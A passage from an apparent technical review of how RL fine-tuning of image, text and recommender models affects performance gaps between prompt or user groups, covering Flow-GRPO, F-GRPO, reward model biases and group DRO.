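All three prompts gain equally in log-odds, but the gap between the first two grows from 48 points to 75. Conversely, rises from 2% to 12% and from 50% to 60% are both ten points, but the first is nearly five times as large in log-odds. Expected reward, the gap and worst-group reward are all measured in percentage points. This scale also suits users, who care how often they get the picture they asked for. Log-odds are more useful for studying what training did to the model, because they don't compress changes near 0% and 100%.

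Log-odds also have a natural baseline here, which is an equal gain for easy and hard prompts. Flow-GRPO's objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. For a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal solution to such an objective multiplies the probability of every correct picture by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Bhatnagar calls this an exact tilt. It multiplies the odds of success by that factor on every prompt, so if training had done only this, the log-odds would rise by the same amount on each one.

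The gain in log-odds varied between prompts. It averaged 1.80, about a factor of six in the odds, and chance could not explain 69% of the variation. Hard prompts tended to gain more. Bhatnagar fitted a line to each prompt's gain against its starting log-odds and got a slope of −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to −0.16. The same procedure gave −0.06 in a simulated exact tilt. A prompt that was unlucky before training tends to look better afterwards, which can produce a negative slope even if hard prompts don't really gain more. To prevent this, Bhatnagar split the pictures into two sets, so that the same counts never determined both a prompt's starting point and its gain.

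A slope of −0.23 means a prompt whose log-odds start one unit lower gains 0.23 more in log-odds. If a prompt at 50% rises to 86%, an exact tilt would raise a prompt at 10% to 40%, whereas the fitted slope raises it to 53%. A uniform gain of 1.80 also underpredicts the overall success rate, giving 61.5% when the observed rate is 68.0%. The estimation procedure accounts for only about 1.7 points of that 6.5-point gap.

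This is evidence against the idea that hard prompts get left behind, but it doesn't show that every gap closed. Extending the fitted line to a prompt that starts at 2% predicts a success rate of about 23% after training. That prompt would then trail the one that rose from 50% to 86% by about 63 percentage points, up from 48 before training.

The result also does not contradict the p(1 − p) formula, which describes the speed of learning rather than its end point. Under plain expected-reward training in the two-outcome example, when a prompt that began at 50% has reached 94%, one that began at 2% has only reached 3%. If training runs five times as long, they reach 99% and 97%. The hard prompt has by then gained far more log-odds, because the easy prompt's learning slowed as it neared 100%. We should expect a negative slope from online training that runs long enough, and Liu and colleagues trained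 for 5,600 steps.

### Equally hard prompts with different results

Averages over types of prompt show that starting difficulty is a poor guide to what training will achieve. The log-odds gains in this table compare the average success rates before and after training:

| Type of prompt | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, unfamiliar objects | 22.0% | 92.4% | 70.4 | 3.8 |
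| Colours and a position | 14.2% | 73.4% | 59.2 | 2.8 |
| Five of one object | 12.0% | 54.0% | 42.0 | 2.2 |
| Three objects, each with a colour | 15.1% | 46.0% | 30.9 | 1.6 |
| Two counts ("four cakes and three chairs") | 9.9% | 16.1% | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Three objects | 74.3% | 82.9% | 8.6 | 0.5 |

Prompts with two counts and prompts with colours and a position were both hard at the start, but training improved the first type by 6 points and the second by 59. Human labels give nearly the same result, with the trained model correct on 18% of the first type and 85% of the second. Bhatnagar suggests that this may be because no training prompt asked for counts of more than one kind of object, but didn't test this. Position prompts, by contrast, made up 41% of the training. The slope of −0.23 may therefore reflect Liu and colleagues' choice of training prompts as much as difficulty.

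When a judge picked the best of several pictures from the untrained model, about four were enough to match one picture from the trained model on prompts without a position, but 32 were not enough on prompts with one. Bhatnagar cites research that traces part of the weakness on positions to training captions, which rarely describe where things are.

The trained model seems to set the layout early. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of the 40 denoising steps and the untrained model for the rest, and 89% of the gain remained. When the untrained model came first, only 30% remained. This may be why DiffExp's low guidance at the start of sampling is useful, since it varies the pictures while their layout is being set.

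### What a log would have contained

Flow-GRPO trained on newly generated pictures, so we can't infer from its results what the same reward would achieve on a fixed log, where the supply of correct examples doesn't grow as the model improves. With reward-weighted fine-tuning in the two-outcome example, the 2% prompt is again at about 4% when the 50% prompt has reached 94%. But after five times as much training, the 2% prompt has only reached 27%, whereas online training on expected reward took it to 97%. This also assumes that the log is large enough to contain any successes.

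In one check in Bhatnagar's study, people looked through up to eight pictures from the untrained model for each prompt until they found a correct one. They found one for about 86% of the prompts that didn't specify a position, but for only 52% of those that did. A log with eight pictures per prompt would therefore contain no correct picture for nearly half of the position prompts. With one picture per prompt, the trained model was correct for 92% of the position prompts.

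Larger logs would help with some prompts but not others. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that only the trained model solved at least once in 128 tries, and 3 that only the untrained model did. With 1,024 tries, the untrained model solved ten of the 20. Most of the other ten combined a position with odd colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. A log of a thousand pictures for that prompt would still contain no correct ones to train on.

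A log might not need to contain that exact prompt, though. None of the test combinations appeared in Flow-GRPO's training either. The model learned positions from simpler prompts, where it initially succeeded 24% of the time, and applied them to harder ones. A log of simple position prompts would contain plenty of correct pictures, and offline training on it might produce some of the same transfer. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat reward-weighted regression, a close relative of reward-weighted fine-tuning, by a large margin, which suggests that the transfer would be weaker. But they compared overall performance, which doesn't show whether reward-weighted regression fell furthest behind on hard prompts.

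The study also covers only one trained model in detail, and one of its two judges was a detector that resembles the training reward. In two human checks, this detector missed more of the untrained model's correct pictures than of the trained model's, mostly on prompts with colours, so the measured gains on those prompts are probably somewhat too large. The finding about positions is more reliable, because people put a single picture from the trained model ahead by 34 to 48 points in every comparison they judged.

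### Choosing prompts by difficulty during training

Liu and colleagues fixed the share of hard prompts before training began, whereas *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it during training. The method starts from Flow-GRPO and uses the same training data. After each set of responses to a prompt, it computes the variance of the rewards. It then makes high-variance prompts more likely to be sampled again, on the grounds that the model can do them sometimes but not reliably. A prompt that isn't sampled becomes slightly more likely to be chosen at every step, so prompts that were too hard early on can be tried again later. The method also favours types of prompt with low average rewards.

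The method reached an overall GenEval score of 0.96, against 0.94 for Flow-GRPO on the same hardware, and matched Flow-GRPO's best score in half the training time. The lowest-scoring type, two objects in different colours, improved the most, from 0.82 to 0.89, and no type got worse. When Li and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, variance-based sampling contributed 0.7 points, the second chances 0.6 and the preference for weak types 0.4. These gains are too small to rank confidently, because a GenEval score varies by about a point with the random seed. The shorter training time is more persuasive, and it fits the idea that uniform sampling generates many pictures for prompts from which the model can learn little more.

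Li and colleagues also tracked which counting prompts the method favoured. Before step 1,100, it mostly chose prompts that asked for three or four objects. By steps 1,800 to 2,000, it mostly chose prompts for six or seven, and after step 2,300, nine or ten. The harder prompts became useful as the model improved, as one would expect if progress on easy prompts prepares the model for hard ones.

Part of this order may come from the reward. Flow-GRPO gives partial credit for counts, so an error of one object lowers the reward by 0.33 on a three-object prompt and by 0.10 on a ten-object prompt. The same spread of errors then produces about eleven times as much reward variance on the three-object prompt, so the method would favour small counts at first even if both were equally easy to learn. This wouldn't explain the later move to large counts, which requires the variance on small counts to fall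 as the model learns them.

The schedule depends on fresh samples. In a log, the variance of a prompt's rewards never changes, so the schedule would never select a prompt that starts with no variance. A developer could still use the logged variance to choose prompts once, before training.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

In experiments on text, *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studies correct answers that a model seldom gives. For example, a mathematics problem might have a common solution by algebra and an unusual one by geometry. An answer can be rare even when its prompt is common, so this kind of rarity doesn't depend on a prompt group's share of the data.

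Let p be the success rate, t the probability of a rare correct answer, and N the number of responses. The chance that a response set gives GRPO an update but contains no rare correct answer is

(1 − t)^N − (p − t)^N − (1 − p)^N.

The first term is the chance that no response is the rare answer. We subtract the chance that every response is a common correct answer and the chance that every response is wrong, since neither case gives an update. In the remaining cases, training raises the probability of the correct answers among the responses. Probabilities must sum to one, so the rare answer can lose probability even as the overall success rate rises.

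The risk of an update that misses the rare answer is greatest for medium-sized sets, because very small sets seldom give an update and very large ones usually include the rare answer. The second column below is calculated for a success rate of 30% and a rare answer with a probability of 2%. The other columns show results that Plyusov and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

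| Responses per prompt | Chance of an update without the rare answer | Correct in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 68% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 79% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The columns match partly by luck, because other values of p and t would put the peak elsewhere. But the formula does predict the dip at medium sizes, and eight is a common choice in practice.

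The result also includes an absolute loss on hard prompts. Before training, the model was correct in 10.9% of single attempts and solved 70.5% of problems within 256 attempts. GRPO with eight responses per prompt more than tripled single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts to 64.1%, so the model must have become worse at some problems that it used to solve occasionally. Average accuracy would not reveal this loss. If a problem's success rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, its expected reward falls by less than one percentage point, but the chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

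Bhatnagar found no such loss in the image model, which still outperformed its starting model on the hardest prompts even with 128 tries. Flow-GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model may explain this. When Plyusov and colleagues added such a penalty to GRPO with eight responses, the model solved 72.0% of problems within 256 attempts, slightly more than the untrained model, and single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

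Their remedy, F-GRPO, makes smaller updates on prompts the model already answers well. It multiplies each update by the share of wrong answers in the response set, raised to a power that is usually one half. A set with seven correct answers out of eight keeps 35% of its update, and a set with one correct answer keeps 94%. With eight responses per prompt, F-GRPO increased single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6% and the share of prompts solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as GRPO achieved with 32 responses. Across nine combinations of model and training method, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 3.9 points, and single-attempt accuracy never fell.

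Much of that improvement may come from smaller updates in general. GRPO with its learning rate lowered to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates achieved about four-fifths of the gain, solving 69.2% of problems within 256 attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy was 37.8%, and F-GRPO remained slightly better on both measures.

The formula concerns rare answers within a prompt, but F-GRPO moves weight from easy prompts to hard ones. Plyusov and colleagues separated the two effects with mazes in which only one sequence of moves counts as correct, so the model had no rare correct answers to lose. GRPO solved 66% to 76% of the mazes in one attempt, depending on the number of responses per prompt, and 67% to 77% within 256 attempts. The extra 255 attempts added little, so the model solved most mazes either nearly always or almost never. F-GRPO solved 74% to 94% in one attempt and 76% to 97% within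 256. Giving easy prompts less weight therefore reduced losses between prompts.

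## Evidence from deployed systems and audits of reward scores

The most direct evidence from a real log concerns pharmacy reminders. Guo and colleagues, whose finding about women and men came up earlier, studied 320,120 messages telling patients that a prescription was ready. Each record describes the patient in 1,578 numbers and gives the send time, which took one of twelve values, and whether the patient picked up the medicine. This is a contextual bandit, with the patient as the prompt and the send time, one of a few possible actions, as the response. (The paper also describes the recorded outcome as a click response. If so, the reward is only a stand-in for collecting the medicine.)

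### How the pickup rates were estimated

The log shows what happened at the time the message went out, but not what would have happened at another time. To fill the gap, Guo and colleagues trained a model on the log to predict the pickup rate for any patient and send time. Such predictions can be badly off for times that the log rarely pairs with a given kind of patient, so they corrected them with the propensity weight u. Each record contributes

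predicted reward at the new time + u × (actual reward − predicted reward at the logged time),

and the average over records estimates how well the new policy would do.

Suppose the log used all twelve times equally often, a new policy always picks 9 a.m., and the model predicts a 70% pickup rate at 9 a.m. when the true rate is 60%. Then u is 12 for records with a 9 a.m. message and 0 for the rest. The records with u = 0, eleven-twelfths of the log, each contribute 0.70. A 9 a.m. record contributes 4.3 if the patient came and −7.7 if not, or −0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.60, which matches the true rate despite the model's error. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are correct.

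| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Policy trained for average reward | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Policy trained with a limit on the gap | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Men also gained, but less than women. With the limit on the gap, men had two more pickups per hundred prescriptions and women had one fewer. If half the patients were women, the average would be 0.765 without the limit and 0.770 with it. A perfectly trained policy can't do better on average with a constraint than without one, so the half-point increase must come from rounding, estimation error or imperfect training. The limit therefore seems to have done little harm to the average pickup rate.

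The constrained method maximises average reward while keeping the gap below a chosen threshold. During training, a multiplier λ grows while the gap is above the threshold and shrinks once it is below. Each record has a weight of 1 + λ if it comes from the worse-off group and 1 − λ if it comes from the better-off group. Guo and colleagues cap λ at 0.5, so a record from the worse-off group can have at most three times the weight of one from the other group.

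Neither rarity nor difficulty obviously explains the wider gap. The paper doesn't give the shares of women and men. Both groups started with pickup rates near 70%, where p(1 − p) is 0.20 for women and 0.21 for men, so the learning signal should have been about equally strong. Perhaps the send time matters more to women. But the constrained policy raised men's pickup rate by two points more than the unconstrained policy did, with little loss, so the unconstrained policy missed some of the gain available to them.

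These results are estimates from the log, since Guo and colleagues report no field trial. The researchers also treat the send times as random, although each message went out as soon as the medicine was available. If routine refills tend to be ready in the morning, and people on long-term medication collect them reliably, morning messages will look more effective than they are. This error could differ between women and men.

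### Gaps that start at zero

Guo and colleagues also built artificial logs from three public datasets. In these logs, the action is a predicted label (such as whether someone earns over $50,000), and the reward is 1 if the prediction is correct. The logging policy chose labels at random in one version and chose the same label 90% of the time in another. They then trained policies to maximize average reward.

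| Data | Groups | Gap before and after, random log | Gap before and after, repetitive log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 0.003, 0.165 | 0.114, 0.172 |
| Income | Race | 0.002, 0.084 | 0.065, 0.092 |
| Drug use | Gender | 0.021, 0.089 | 0.089, 0.094 |
| Drug use | Education | 0.006, 0.086 | 0.131, 0.072 |
| Student grades | Parents' education | 0.021, 0.138 | 0.036, 0.158 |

The random logs are a weak test of whether training widens the gap. Random guessing between two labels is right half the time in every group, so the gap starts near zero and has almost no room to shrink. The repetitive logs start with real gaps, of which three grew clearly, one barely changed and one shrank by almost half. Both groups' rewards rose in all ten cases.

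The constraint's effect on average reward also varied. Across fifteen comparisons in the main results, the constraint always narrowed the gap, while average reward ranged from 0.048 below the unconstrained policy's to 0.033 above it. RobinHood, an older method that requires a high-probability guarantee on the gap, did much worse with a strict threshold. On the drug data, its average reward fell to 0.137 in one case, below the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing among the four labels.

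### What twelve send times can show about text and images

The reminder log covers twelve send times, with about 27,000 records for each on average. Both groups have many successes, and u would never exceed 12 if the times were equally common. A gap can therefore widen even when the log contains everything the policy needs, so missing successes are not a necessary cause.

A text or image log differs in most of these respects. A hard prompt may have no successes at all, and whole-response propensity weights would make a doubly robust correction far too noisy. These differences suggest larger gaps for text and images. But the small network that chose send times started from scratch, whereas a language model starts with skills that transfer between groups, which could narrow the gaps. For example, training in English improved results for Swahili speakers. We can't tell from the reminder study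 which effect is larger.

### Shoppers with unusual tastes

Recommender systems also learn from logs, and users with uncommon tastes often get worse recommendations. In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which item a user of an online shop will view next, using 364,943 product views by 22,178 users. The model's score is highest when that item tops a list of twenty recommendations and zero when the list omits it. The researchers sorted users by the share of popular items in their histories into three groups, each supplying a third of the training data. The model scored 0.214 for users with niche tastes, 0.210 for those with mixed tastes and 0.240 for those with popular tastes.

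Niche users did 11% worse than popular-taste users, and the mixed group did slightly worse still. When Acharya and colleagues changed the group boundaries so that the niche and popular groups each supplied 10% of the data and the mixed group 80%, the mixed group had the lowest score, at 0.218, compared with 0.232 for niche users. Standard training ignores these groups, so changing the boundaries affects who belongs to each group but not how much weight any user gets. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that small groups are served worst.

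Niche users want items that each appear in few histories. These items are rare responses, which may call for a different remedy from rare prompt groups. Weighting items in inverse proportion to their frequency lowered the scores of all three groups when the groups were equal in size, whereas concentrating on the users with the highest loss in each batch raised all three.

Performance is hard to measure for very small groups. Acharya and colleagues also sorted users by the length of their histories, and in the most uneven split only 20 users were classed as having long histories. Those 20 users' average score was 0.013, against 0.282 for users with medium histories. The gap suggests severe neglect, but one user can change a 20-user average by as much as 0.05, and even a method that raised the score to 0.155 produced no statistically significant improvement.

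This kind of training resembles reward-weighted fine-tuning in which every viewed item has a reward of 1. It involves no failures to learn from and no generated responses. What users view also depends partly on what the shop displays.

### Chatbot and advertising logs

English supplied more than half of both public chatbot logs described earlier, and most other languages had tiny shares. Few messages receive user feedback, so these languages have very little of it. Han and colleagues report one heart per thousand messages for Meta's chatbot. At that rate, a log of a million messages would contain about 600 hearts for a language with 60% of the traffic and about 10 for a language with 1%.

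Meta checked its reward model, which predicts the hearts users leave, by averaging its scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users left. This strong correlation between averages doesn't establish that a given score means the same thing for a birthday poem and a tax question. Hearts cluster in a few topics, so a model that predicts them well must partly predict the topic, and it could score a mediocre poem above an excellent answer about tax.

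Meta's training method sampled four responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, so a topic's general popularity couldn't affect the choice. But the reward still had a narrow meaning. The version that earned 28% more hearts had a more bubbly tone and scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety. A user who wanted a plain answer about tax had no obvious reason to prefer this version. Han and colleagues warn that optimizing too hard for the reward produces repeated affectionate sign-offs.

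Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, similarly trained a reward model on versions of past Facebook ads that differed in text but had the same image, title and target audience. The reward model learned which version got more clicks per view, so an advertiser whose products attract few clicks is at no disadvantage. They then trained a text generator online against this reward model. In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, the generator raised the click-through rate by 6.7% over a model that imitated curated ads.

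Comparing versions of the same ad removes differences in baseline click rate between ads, but not differences in noise. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3.0% and another 3.3%. With 100,000 views each, the better text will almost certainly have the higher observed click rate. With 1,000 views each, it will only about 65% of the time. Unless the developer filters or weights the comparisons, a small advertiser's data will be much less reliable than a large one's, and a reward model may learn less about what works for the kinds of products that small advertisers sell.

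### How faulty rewards create and hide gaps

The effect of noise is easiest to see with rewards of 0 and 1. Let h be the chance that a correct response receives the reward, and f the chance that an incorrect one does. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is

p × h + (1 − p) × f,

and its gradient is (h − f) times the gradient of p. Training on expected reward still favours correct responses as long as h is larger than f, but it does so more slowly.

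The table compares two hypothetical groups that are equally common and both start at a true success rate of 50%. The reward is accurate in group A. In group B it is either lenient, passing half of the incorrect responses, or strict, failing half of the correct ones, and h − f is 0.5 in both cases. The results are for the point when A reaches 90%, assuming separate parameters for each group and small exact gradient steps.

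| | True success rate, before and after | Recorded success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, accurate reward | 50%, 90% | 50%, 90% |
| Group B, lenient reward | 50%, 80% | 75%, 90% |
| Group B, strict reward | 50%, 80% | 25%, 40% |

The lenient reward creates a ten-point gap that doesn't show in the reward scores. A developer would see B start 25 points ahead of A and finish level with it, and might conclude that training had made the groups equal. Under the strict reward, B looks hard even though it is easy, and the developer would see it fall from 25 points behind A to 50 points behind, when the true gap is only ten. Raising B's weight would help in both cases because it makes up for the weaker gradient, but the developer would see a reason to do it only under the strict reward.

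The two kinds of error also affect reward-weighted fine-tuning differently. Strict scoring halves B's weight but leaves its target at 100% correct, since every rewarded response is correct. Lenient scoring raises B's weight by half but lowers its target to 67% correct, because a third of the rewarded responses are wrong. Lenient scoring can therefore be worse for a group than strict scoring if there are enough records.

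### Scores that drift between topics

Another problem is that training doesn't determine the absolute level of a learned reward model's scores. These models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a physics prompt wouldn't change the loss.

In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a standard reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave clearly different ranges of scores to the two types of data. They point out that a rejected answer to one prompt can then score higher than a preferred answer to another, and worry that this will steer a policy towards one type of data.

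Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores makes no difference to exact expected-reward training, GRPO or SWiFt, but it does affect reward-weighted fine-tuning. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a 50% success rate, but one gets rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. That group then gets 75% of the total weight, which gives it more influence over the shared parameters, but the success rate it is trained toward falls from 100% to 67%.

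An offset also makes group means incomparable. In the last example, the means are 1.5 and 0.5 although the groups do equally well, so worst-group training would needlessly concentrate on the second group.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao et al., 2025) measured offsets in reward scores between academic fields. The study used 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Eight reward models scored each paper's real abstract as the response to a request to write an abstract for its title. If the experts' abstracts are equally good in every field, the mean scores should match. In each model, they differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

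Song and colleagues divide the largest difference between two fields by the model's mean score, which gives results from 9.8% to 263%. These percentages are less informative than they look because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the mean, but adding ten points to every score reduces it to 9%. This also undermines their conclusion that the best reward models are the fairest, which rests on the same ratio. The share of variation in scores that the field accounts for doesn't depend on the zero point, and it can be calculated from their significance tests. It ranges from 3% in the most even model to 18% in the least even. Nemotron-4-340B, which ranked first on a general benchmark of reward models and looks fair by the ratio, has the second-highest share, at 16%.

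Most of the models favoured the same fields. For five of the other seven, the field averages had a correlation above 0.8 with Nemotron's. The models may have learned this preference from similar training data, or the abstracts may really differ in how well they answer the request, since fields have different conventions on length and clarity. A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only the form. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) takes this approach to look for bias against African American Language in reward models, partly with texts that people have translated between dialects.

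### Agreement with different groups of people

A reward model that ranks responses wrongly is harmful under every training method, unlike an offset, which is harmless under some. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested rankings with PRISM, a public dataset in which over 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot responses to their own prompts and answered a survey about themselves. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they checked whether each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the user, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

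| Groups defined by | Difference in agreement between the highest and lowest group, across nine models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

A ten-point difference in agreement could mean a threefold difference in useful signal. If a reward model picks the better of two responses with probability q, the average push towards the better one is proportional to 2q − 1, which is 0.30 at 65% agreement and 0.10 at 55%.

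Some of the spread is probably due to chance, however. The difference between the highest and lowest of many groups tends to be large when some of the groups are small. Ten groups with the same true agreement, and 300 independent comparisons each, would typically show a difference of about nine points. Li and colleagues found significant variation by religion in eight of the nine models, but in the remaining model a difference of 10.1 points could easily have arisen by chance. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each person supplied several. I trust the pattern across models more than any one figure. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) supports this view, because it found that the relative alignment of social groups was consistent across reward models while the absolute level was not.

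These groups consist of people rather than prompts, so low agreement could reflect either different tastes or different questions. If the cause is taste, averaging favours the majority, as *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* also argues. If the cause is the questions, the low agreement is a prompt-group problem, and more comparisons on those questions might solve it. PRISM includes both the prompts and the survey answers, so a study could try to separate the two explanations by comparing people who asked about the same topics.

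Repairing a reward model can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give equal scores to answers that GPT-4o had written in the voices of different groups, while penalizing large changes from the original model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average difference in agreement across groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy on a general benchmark also fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the category. Part of the apparent improvement in fairness may come from this lower accuracy, because a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group equally often.

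### Image reward models

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited several reward models that developers use to train and evaluate image generators. They kept the generators' parameters fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts, step by step, to raise the reward. The resulting changes in the picture show which features raise the reward.

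One set of prompts specified the person's gender and race, as in a photo of a Black woman holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore, which predicts which picture people would choose, raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for prompts about women and 7 points for prompts about men. This unwanted change was nearly three times as large in one prompt group as in the other, but someone who tracked only PickScore would have seen improvement.

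The other prompts didn't mention race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues first found starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor, and then optimised the reward. These are the average shares of pictures of Asian, Black and Latino people that a classifier labelled White afterwards:

| Reward | Changed to White |
|---|---|
| HPS (human preference) | 89% |
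| ImageReward (human preference) | 76% |
| CLIP (match between text and image) | 36% |
| PickScore (human preference) | 21% |
| Fine detail only, not learned from data | 20% |

The last row is a control. Optimising for fine detail, which is unrelated to people's preferences, changed the label in a fifth of cases because the process disturbs the picture and the classifier makes mistakes. On race, PickScore changed the label no more often than this, whereas HPS changed it about 70 percentage points more often. When the researchers minimised the HPS score instead, the share of changed labels fell to about 25%, so raising the score caused most of the changes.

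This second experiment used the same prompt for everyone, so race was a feature of the response, and the results bear only indirectly on prompt groups. If a reward scores White faces higher whatever the prompt, it may give high scores to the pictures for "a Black doctor" that follow the prompt least closely. That would make the reward less reliable for these prompts than for prompts about White doctors, but the study didn't measure this. It also didn't fine-tune a generator. It adjusted the noise separately for each picture, and this can produce extremes that a trained model, held close to its starting point, might never reach.

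### The missing logs

No public log from a large deployed text or image model seems to include all the prompts, responses, rewards and group labels needed for a study like the one on prescription reminders. Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had released no user prompts with demographic data.

Some public datasets have part of the data needed. PRISM has ratings and personal details, but from study participants, who are far fewer than a commercial chatbot's users. Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, records which of several generated images the users of a web app preferred, but the users were anonymous. Anonymity matters less when the groups are languages or topics, since a researcher can label the prompts from their text. It is harder to obtain the rewards that a company trained on and an independent check of their accuracy in each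 group. A few hundred responses per language, rated by fluent speakers, would be enough to reveal a large difference in h or f. Without that check, even a researcher with a complete log couldn't tell whether the model serves a group badly or the reward scores that group's responses inaccurately.

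## Experiments that change the weights or the objective

Raising a prompt group's weight tests whether the group performs poorly because it has little influence on the average that training optimizes. If its reward rises only when the other groups' rewards fall, the groups need different values of the same parameters, and the developer has to choose which groups to favor.

The simplest change gives every group the same total weight, as the prompt ratio did in the earlier example of an evenly split population. This corrects for rarity alone. Two groups that are equally common already have equal weights, however much harder one of them is. (DISCO's domain weight is a milder version, which did little for average scores on its own.)

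### How group DRO moves the weights

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training. It works with a loss, which is high when the model does badly, and tries to make the highest group loss as low as possible. Training only on whichever group is currently worst would make the model lurch from one group to another, so the method moves the weights gradually. Each update has four steps:

1. Measure each group's mean loss.
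2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss).
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Train the model on the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. The second step gives 0.9 × e^0.2 = 1.099 and 0.1 × e^0.8 = 0.223. Dividing each by their sum, 1.322, gives new weights of 0.83 and 0.17.

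If the losses stayed the same, B would have more than half the weight after four updates and 98% after ten. With a smaller step size of 0.01, B would need 367 updates to pass half the weight. Normally B's loss falls as B gains weight, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

Group DRO increases a group's weight when its loss is high, whether because of rarity, difficulty or something else. The update doesn't include the number of records. Group DRO can therefore address more causes of a performance gap than equal weights can, but it is a less specific test because an improvement doesn't show which cause was responsible.

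### A test on stored preferences

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to stored comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt was better. They combined it with two offline methods. One is DPO, whose loss for a comparison is

−log σ(β × h),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), β is a constant, and h is how much more the log-probability of the preferred response has risen during training than that of the rejected one. The other, IPO, uses (h − 1/(2β))², so it aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Before training h is zero for every comparison, so all groups start with the same loss. The weights move apart only when the model learns some groups' preferences faster than others'.

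The algorithm draws one record at a time, so a group with 10% of the records comes up about once in ten steps. To compensate, it divides each record's loss by its group's share of the records. A loss of 0.8 in this group then counts as 8 when it is drawn, which averages 0.8 per step.

The groups in this study are groups of people, but Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to each prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently, as it can with prompt groups.

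Their first experiment was artificial. Each prompt was a point in a square, the policy chose among eight responses, and the researchers knew the true rewards. Two groups shared four policy parameters, but the ideal values for one group were the other group's values in swapped order, so no single set of values suited both. The researchers used 300 comparisons as training data and averaged the results over twenty runs for each of three settings.

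When the groups differed only in size, group DRO left the worse-off group with a slightly lower loss than equal weights did. In the second setting, the groups were the same size but had different kinds of responses, which made one group's preferences harder to learn. Equal weights changed nothing there, while group DRO still reduced the worse-off group's loss. When the groups differed in both ways, group DRO did much better than equal weights.

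The second setting is the most informative because it rules out size as the cause of the gap. All these results are for whichever group did worse, so they don't measure what the other group lost.

For a more realistic test, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. For each of five countries, they used the most popular answer to a question as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They trained the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B five times with ordinary IPO and five times with the group DRO version. Compared with ordinary IPO, group DRO lowered the loss for the worst-off country, ranked that country's preferred answers correctly more often, and brought the countries' losses closer together.

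Two of the five countries were behind before this stage of training, and group DRO raised their weights. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions, 712, so equal weights would have reduced its influence and, if it was one of the two, might have made the worst result worse. China had the fewest questions, 309, and did comparatively well. Ramesh and colleagues report that group DRO has no significant advantage when the groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

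### When the worst-off group is also small

Raising a group's weight doesn't give it more records. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) proves an upper limit on how far a group-robust policy learned from a fixed log can fall short of the best one. The proof covers one yes-or-no decision per person, such as whether to treat a patient. Part of the limit is a weighted sum of the groups' estimation errors, and each group's error shrinks as its number of records grows.

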